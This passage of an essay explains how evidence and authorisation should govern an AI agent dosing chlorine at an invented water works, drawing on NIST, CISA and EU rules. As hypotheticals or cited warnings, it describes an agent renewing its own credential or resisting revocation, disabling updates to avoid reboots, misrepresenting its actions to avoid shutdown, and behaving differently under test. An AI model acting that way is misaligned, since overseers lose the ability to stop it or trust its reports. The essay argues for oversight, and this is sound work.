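| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Red-team tests, rollback drill, and the threat model if the agent has new abilities | Timing of the handover, if the monitor, pump and backup are the same |
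| New tool for the agent | Threat model, access review and red-team tests | Alarm tests of the chlorine probes |
| New right for another account | Access review, and any red-team test that relied on the old permissions | Alarm tests and handover timing |
| Larger pump or lower minimum flow | Handover timing, and red-team tests that measured simulated chlorine | Access review, if the new pump has the same accounts and controls |
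| New probe or calibration solution | Alarm tests and the claim that the probes fail independently | Access review |
| New attack method or more capable attackers | Threat model and clean red-team results | Rollback drill, unless the new attack can reach the backups |
| Experienced operators leave | Drills that depended on their skills | Tests of automatic protections |

Lee and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on models that another company controls and may update without notice, so the owner can't assume that the approved version is still running. A contract that lets the water works postpone updates would help, as would checking the files each time the agent starts. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the owner can't check its files and has to rely on the supplier's word or repeated tests.

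*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao) describes a prototype that automates part of this work. The prototype ties each safety result to a cryptographic hash of the tested file, like the file code in the water works' deployment envelope. It also records the test conditions and blocks any deployment that doesn't meet a set policy. This could prevent someone from using last year's red-team result to approve this month's model.

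Combining results for several components is harder to automate. In one of Zhao's examples, two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the combined system gets the lower score. Even that score can be too high, because a system can be weaker than any of its parts. In the test of ChatGPT Agent described earlier, two flaws that had seemed harmless became serious when the testers combined them with a third attack. The hash also covers only the files, so it would stay the same if the technician opened a faulty bottle of calibration solution.

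## Authorisation: who permits operation, within what limits and for how long

Even a complete assurance case can't settle how much risk is acceptable, so someone with authority has to decide and answer for the outcome. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that the invented water works' agent has at most a 1.5 per cent chance of causing an overdose in the next year. With the same evidence, a works that can switch the town to a second source of water might accept that risk, while one that supplies a hospital might not, because an overdose there would do more damage.

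### How NIST separates evidence from permission

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) separates the people who gather evidence on a system's security from the person who decides whether it may operate. US federal agencies must follow the framework, which NIST describes as a seven-step process that any organisation can use. In the assessment step, assessors examine the security measures and report their findings, including deficiencies. The system's owner combines their reports with the security plan and a schedule for repairing known weaknesses. In the authorisation step, a senior manager called the authorising official studies this package and permits or refuses operation.

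In its answers to common questions about authorisation, NIST (2021) says that a system's owner can't also be its authorising official, because that would create a conflict of interest. A deputy can do the official's preparatory work but can't accept the risk. At the water works, the operations manager who bought the agent to save money therefore couldn't approve it, but the director responsible for water quality could.

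The permission covers a defined boundary, which at the water works would include the agent with its memory and tools, the pump's controller, both chlorine probes and the conventional controller. It comes with conditions and either an end date or a set frequency of review. The official can bring the end date forward, and can withdraw the permission if the risk becomes unacceptable or if the owner breaks the conditions or a relevant law or policy.

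Certain events call for a review before the scheduled date. NIST lists new threats, significant changes to the system or its surroundings, changes in the supply chain, a rise in the number of faults that monitoring finds, and the arrival of a new authorising official. A new official is a reason for review even if the system hasn't changed, because the permission rested on one person's judgement that the risk was acceptable, and the successor may disagree.

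Type authorisation and joint authorisation could both suit a water works. If ten works bought the same agent, a type authorisation could cover the parts that are identical everywhere, but each works would still have to accept the risks of its own river, pumps and staff. In a joint authorisation, several officials accept the risk together, and the permission lasts only while they agree. The works' director could share the decision with the town's public health officer, which would give the people who drink the water some say.

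The framework makes clear who is accountable, but it can't make that person careful. Officials signed off the Nimrod's safety case too.

### Why a system can't extend its own permission

The case against letting a system prolong its own operation or add to its own rights has five steps:

1. Every test, review and drill concerns a particular configuration (the model, its tools and its rights), a particular envelope and a particular period.
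2. A new right changes the configuration. It usually widens the envelope too, because the system can now do things that nobody tested.
3. Continued running takes the system beyond the period that the evidence covers. The system also accumulates state, such as stored notes, scheduled jobs and open connections.
4. An official who wants to permit wider rights or a longer run therefore needs new evidence, or must knowingly accept the gap.
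5. A system that takes extra rights or time by itself bypasses the official's decision. It also weakens the official's power to stop it, and the rollback plan depends on that power.

Suppose the works lets the agent reduce the flow through the plant to save electricity, as well as adjust the chlorine within the approved range. The two permissions could be unsafe together even if each seems harmless alone. Chlorine rises faster when the flow is low, so the 15-minute handover might no longer keep the water below 4.0 mg/L. The red team's 300 failed attacks don't rule this out, because the agent they tested couldn't reduce the flow itself.

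CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If two operators dosed by hand successfully in a January drill but haven't touched the pump since, the drill is weaker evidence by December that they can still do it. Even if the system and the operators' skills stay the same, the chance of at least one failure grows with time, as the earlier calculation showed.

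Losing the ability to revoke the agent's access is the most serious step, because it undermines the other protections. The works' rollback plan starts by handing dosing to the conventional controller and removing the agent's write access. If the agent has obtained another credential, removing the original one may not stop it. Suppose a fault starts at 3.0 mg/L and chlorine rises by 0.05 mg/L a minute. A handover after 15 minutes would limit the peak to 3.75 mg/L, but without one the level would pass 4.0 mg/L after 20 minutes and reach 6.0 mg/L after an hour. The official accepted the risk of a fault that staff could end within 15 minutes, which is much smaller than the risk of one they can't end.

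An agent can cause this problem without wishing to survive. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Staff therefore need to test whether they can stop an agent rather than rely on its account.

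The extension is unacceptable even if the outcome is good. If the water-works agent renewed its own credential for a week and dosed perfectly, the town would be unharmed, but staff would have discovered that the expiry date doesn't work. They would have to repair that control before anyone relied on it again.

Extra rights can also reduce danger. For example, a right to close the outlet valve could let the agent keep unsafe water from reaching the town. Someone would still have to check how often the agent might close the valve by mistake and cut off the supply.

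Limits are harder to justify in an emergency. Suppose the river really is contaminated one night and the water needs a set-point of 3.2 mg/L. An agent that respects its limit has to wait for the duty engineer, and the delay could harm people. The official can reduce the delay by approving an emergency procedure in advance, in which the engineer confirms the contamination with a second test. I think the remaining delay is worth accepting, because the outsider in the threat model would send a false report of contamination.

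### Earning wider permission

People often earn responsibility through a good record, as when a trainee pilot flies with an instructor before flying alone. It seems unreasonable to ignore such a record just because software produced it. If the agent has run one treatment line for six months without a breach, the official has better grounds for renewing the same permission than for first granting it.

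The record is weaker evidence for a wider permission, partly because it reflects the supervisors' work as well as the agent's. Suppose the agent recommends set-points for a year, and operators reject 12 of its 2,000 recommendations, including three that would have caused an overdose. The works' record shows no overdoses, but an agent with direct control might have caused three. Before giving the agent that control, the official should examine the rejected recommendations.

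The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation increases an agent's independence in steps. Continuous evaluation shows when to widen its scope and when to take autonomy back. They also advise developers to test agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. The water works might use these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
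|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Calculate set-points that nobody uses | Threat model and tests on a simulated plant |
| Advice | Recommend set-points to an operator | Comparison of its shadow set-points with the operators' choices, in clean and dirty water |
| Narrow control | Set 1.8 to 2.2 mg/L on one line, for a week at a time | Red-team tests, access review, alarm tests, rollback drill and a study of rejected recommendations |
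| Wider control | Set 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L on one line, for 30 days at a time | The same tests at the wider range, and an explanation for every handover |

The authorising official decides when the agent moves up a stage. It helps to write down beforehand which results would rule out the next stage, because it is harder to refuse once the works has started saving money.

An AI agent that behaves differently when tested might treat the early stages of a trial period as a test. Good behaviour in those stages therefore counts for less than evidence about independent protections, such as the range limit in the pump's controller.

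The agencies also suggest giving each agent a trust score and lowering it when the agent behaves unusually. Reducing an agent's rights automatically is usually safe if a replacement is ready. Increasing them automatically would be a mistake, because the agent could gain rights after a run of easy days without anyone deciding to grant them. The works could let software reduce the agent's rights at any hour but require the official's signature to restore or widen them. The works would then sometimes lose a few days of useful service after a false alarm.

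### Continuous authorisation

Another objection is that end dates are obsolete. A system permitted to operate for three years could become unsafe on its second day, or be as safe at the end as it was at the start. Continuous monitoring can detect a change when it happens, and staff don't have to rebuild a large file of documents for a date set years earlier.

In September 2025, the US Department of War (2025), formerly the Department of Defense, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, promising a "continuously monitored, and actively defended environment". Sivesind (2025), in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management*, reports that it replaces the department's version of the Risk Management Framework and its periodic checkpoints, and that security professionals had long criticised the older approach for relying on static checklists. The announcement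 describes what the department intends, so it isn't evidence that the new method prevents more attacks.

NIST's framework allows an organisation to drop the end date from an authorisation once the system has received an ordinary one, provided the organisation has a robust monitoring programme. Under this continuous authorisation, the official reviews the monitoring results at a set frequency and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. Certain events trigger an immediate review, and a serious failure of the monitoring can be a reason to reauthorise the system or withdraw its permission.

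The two arrangements differ most when nobody makes a decision. If the official is ill and misses the monthly review, a permission with an end date lapses and the conventional controller takes over, whereas under continuous authorisation the agent may keep running until someone notices. The works can combine the two by having the credential service renew the agent's credentials for 30 days only after the official has signed the review. Monitoring can still end the permission sooner.

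Automated monitoring also can't easily detect that a newly published attack has made last year's red-team test out of date, even if it checks every hour that the agent's files haven't changed. NIST's framework calls for manual assessments where automated tools leave gaps. For an AI controller, those assessments would include new red-team tests and rollback drills, and each needs its own date or triggering event.

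### When stopping is dangerous

An expired authorisation could cause harm if it stopped a system that people depend on, such as one that disinfects a town's water. NIST says that if an official denies authorisation to a system already in operation, "all activity is halted". That may be reasonable for an office database, but it would be reckless for a chlorine pump if halting left nobody controlling the dose.

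The town needs its water dosed correctly, but it doesn't need this particular agent to do it, so the conventional controller should take over when the agent's permission ends. CISA and ASD's ACSC call for failsafe mechanisms that return any process using AI to traditional automation or manual operation. They also want owners to include plans for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their existing safety procedures.

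This works only if the replacement is ready, so the permission has to require it. If the works needs to repair the conventional controller for two days, it should put an operator in charge of dosing before the repair starts. Otherwise the agent would have no backup, and nobody could safely withdraw its permission until the repair was finished.

Some tasks can't be stopped safely partway through. Suppose a driverless taxi's permit expires at midnight while it is carrying a passenger on a freeway. Stopping in the traffic lane would be dangerous, so the permit should prevent new trips after midnight but let the car finish the current one. Serious faults need a different rule, because finishing the trip could be more dangerous than pulling over at the next safe place. The official issuing the permit has to set both rules before the first trip.

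The works can also choose in advance which events end the permission automatically:

- **Immediate handover:** the two chlorine readings differ too much, the agent's files don't match the approved version, or the agent tries to use a right it doesn't have.
- **Handover when the period ends:** the official hasn't signed the renewal, or staff have missed a monthly alarm test.
- **Prompt decision by the official:** the supplier reports a flaw, or another works has an incident with the same agent.

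An attacker could deliberately trigger the conditions that automatically take the agent out of service. If the agent's replacement performs badly, the owner would need to improve it before relying on those conditions.

If a system has no adequate replacement, the official should require one before approving the system, or restrict the system to work that people can safely interrupt. This applies even if the operator argues that the system is too important to stop and must have permanent permission, because that importance also makes an undetected fault more damaging, and without a replacement staff would have no safe way to respond. A replacement costs money and staff need to practise using it, so an owner could reasonably decide that the AI system isn't worth having.

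### Rules for infrastructure, devices, vehicles and machines

Current rules divide these decisions in different ways. Some limit a product before anyone buys it, and others limit a company's use of it:

| Rules | What they limit | What triggers renewed review | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology | AI's direct control without a person involved, and its lasting access to the plant's network | Outputs below the owner's performance or safety thresholds | The plant's operator |
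| US change control plans for medical devices | Changes that a manufacturer can make without applying again | A change outside the plan | The manufacturer, or the regulator through a recall |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | A type of vehicle, and the manufacturer's security and update processes | Expiry of the manufacturer's certificates, or a change that affects the approval | National approval authorities, mainly for new vehicles |
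| California's driverless vehicle permits | The company, its vehicles, and where and when they drive | A request to drive in new places or conditions | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's intended purpose and assessed design | A substantial change that the provider didn't plan at the first assessment | The organisation using it, the provider or national authorities |
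| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine's task and movement space | A substantial modification that adds a hazard or increases a risk | The machine's operator or national authorities |

The operational technology guidance is the most relevant to the water works, but it is voluntary. Nine agencies from seven countries issued it on 3 December 2025. According to NSA (2025), one of its main messages is to use AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. In a fictional example in the guidance, the owner of a generator sets targets in advance, such as 25 per cent less downtime. An owner could use such targets to withdraw permission for an AI system that is safe but not useful.

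CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need permanent access to the plant. They also advise that contracts let the operator disable AI features. The invented agent departs from the first recommendation because it changes set-points without human approval. The works would have to justify this with the narrow range, the independent probe and the tested handover. The guidance sets no end date for an AI system's permission and doesn't require a named official to grant it, so the works would have to add both.

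The agencies also recommend regularly updating models with new plant data. This could make a model more accurate, but each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles the same problem in medical devices with predetermined change control plans. In its plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

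In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve planned changes to a device in advance, and the agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The water works' official could likewise approve monthly retraining on new river data in advance. Each retrained version would have to pass the same red-team tests and keep the same set-point range. The plan would not cover permission to adjust the flow, however well the retrained agent performed.

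UN Regulations 155 and 156 cover vehicles in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not the United States. Regulation 155 deals with cybersecurity and requires manufacturers to report on their monitoring at least once a year. Regulation 156 deals with software updates and requires vehicles to be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state if an update fails. Manufacturers need certificates for both their cybersecurity and software update processes, each valid for at most three years. Withdrawing approval for a vehicle type mainly affects new vehicles, so it is a slow way to stop cars already on the road.

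UN regulators, for example, have widened the permission for automated driving in stages. Regulation 157 at first allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 kilometres an hour on suitable roads. A later amendment, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed automated lane changes. UN negotiators then prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in service.

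Vehicle permits control operation more directly. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company needs approval before it extends its service to new kinds of road or new conditions. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit immediately, as it did with Cruise, or restrict where and when a company's vehicles may drive. A partial restriction lets the regulator act on a fault without ending the whole service.

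The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The water-works agent might qualify, because its failure could endanger people's health. The Act requires human oversight, including a way to interrupt the system safely. An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system endangers health or safety. A provider can plan changes at the first assessment, much as the FDA allows, and make them later without a new one.

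These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, including water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to forbidding a machine from extending its own permission. Under it, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, but it is unclear whether this requirement covers a model that stops learning before sale. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties,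 so a factory that gave its robot arm a new, more dangerous ability could have to repeat the assessment.

A product can satisfy the rules for its sale and still be unsuitable for a particular plant. The regulator or assessor doesn't know that the technician uses one calibration solution for both probes, or that only one operator can dose by hand. The works must therefore make its own authorisation decision, even if the agent has every required certificate. It also needs a duty engineer with the authority to stop the agent, because no outside body could intervene within the 15 minutes available to prevent an overdose.
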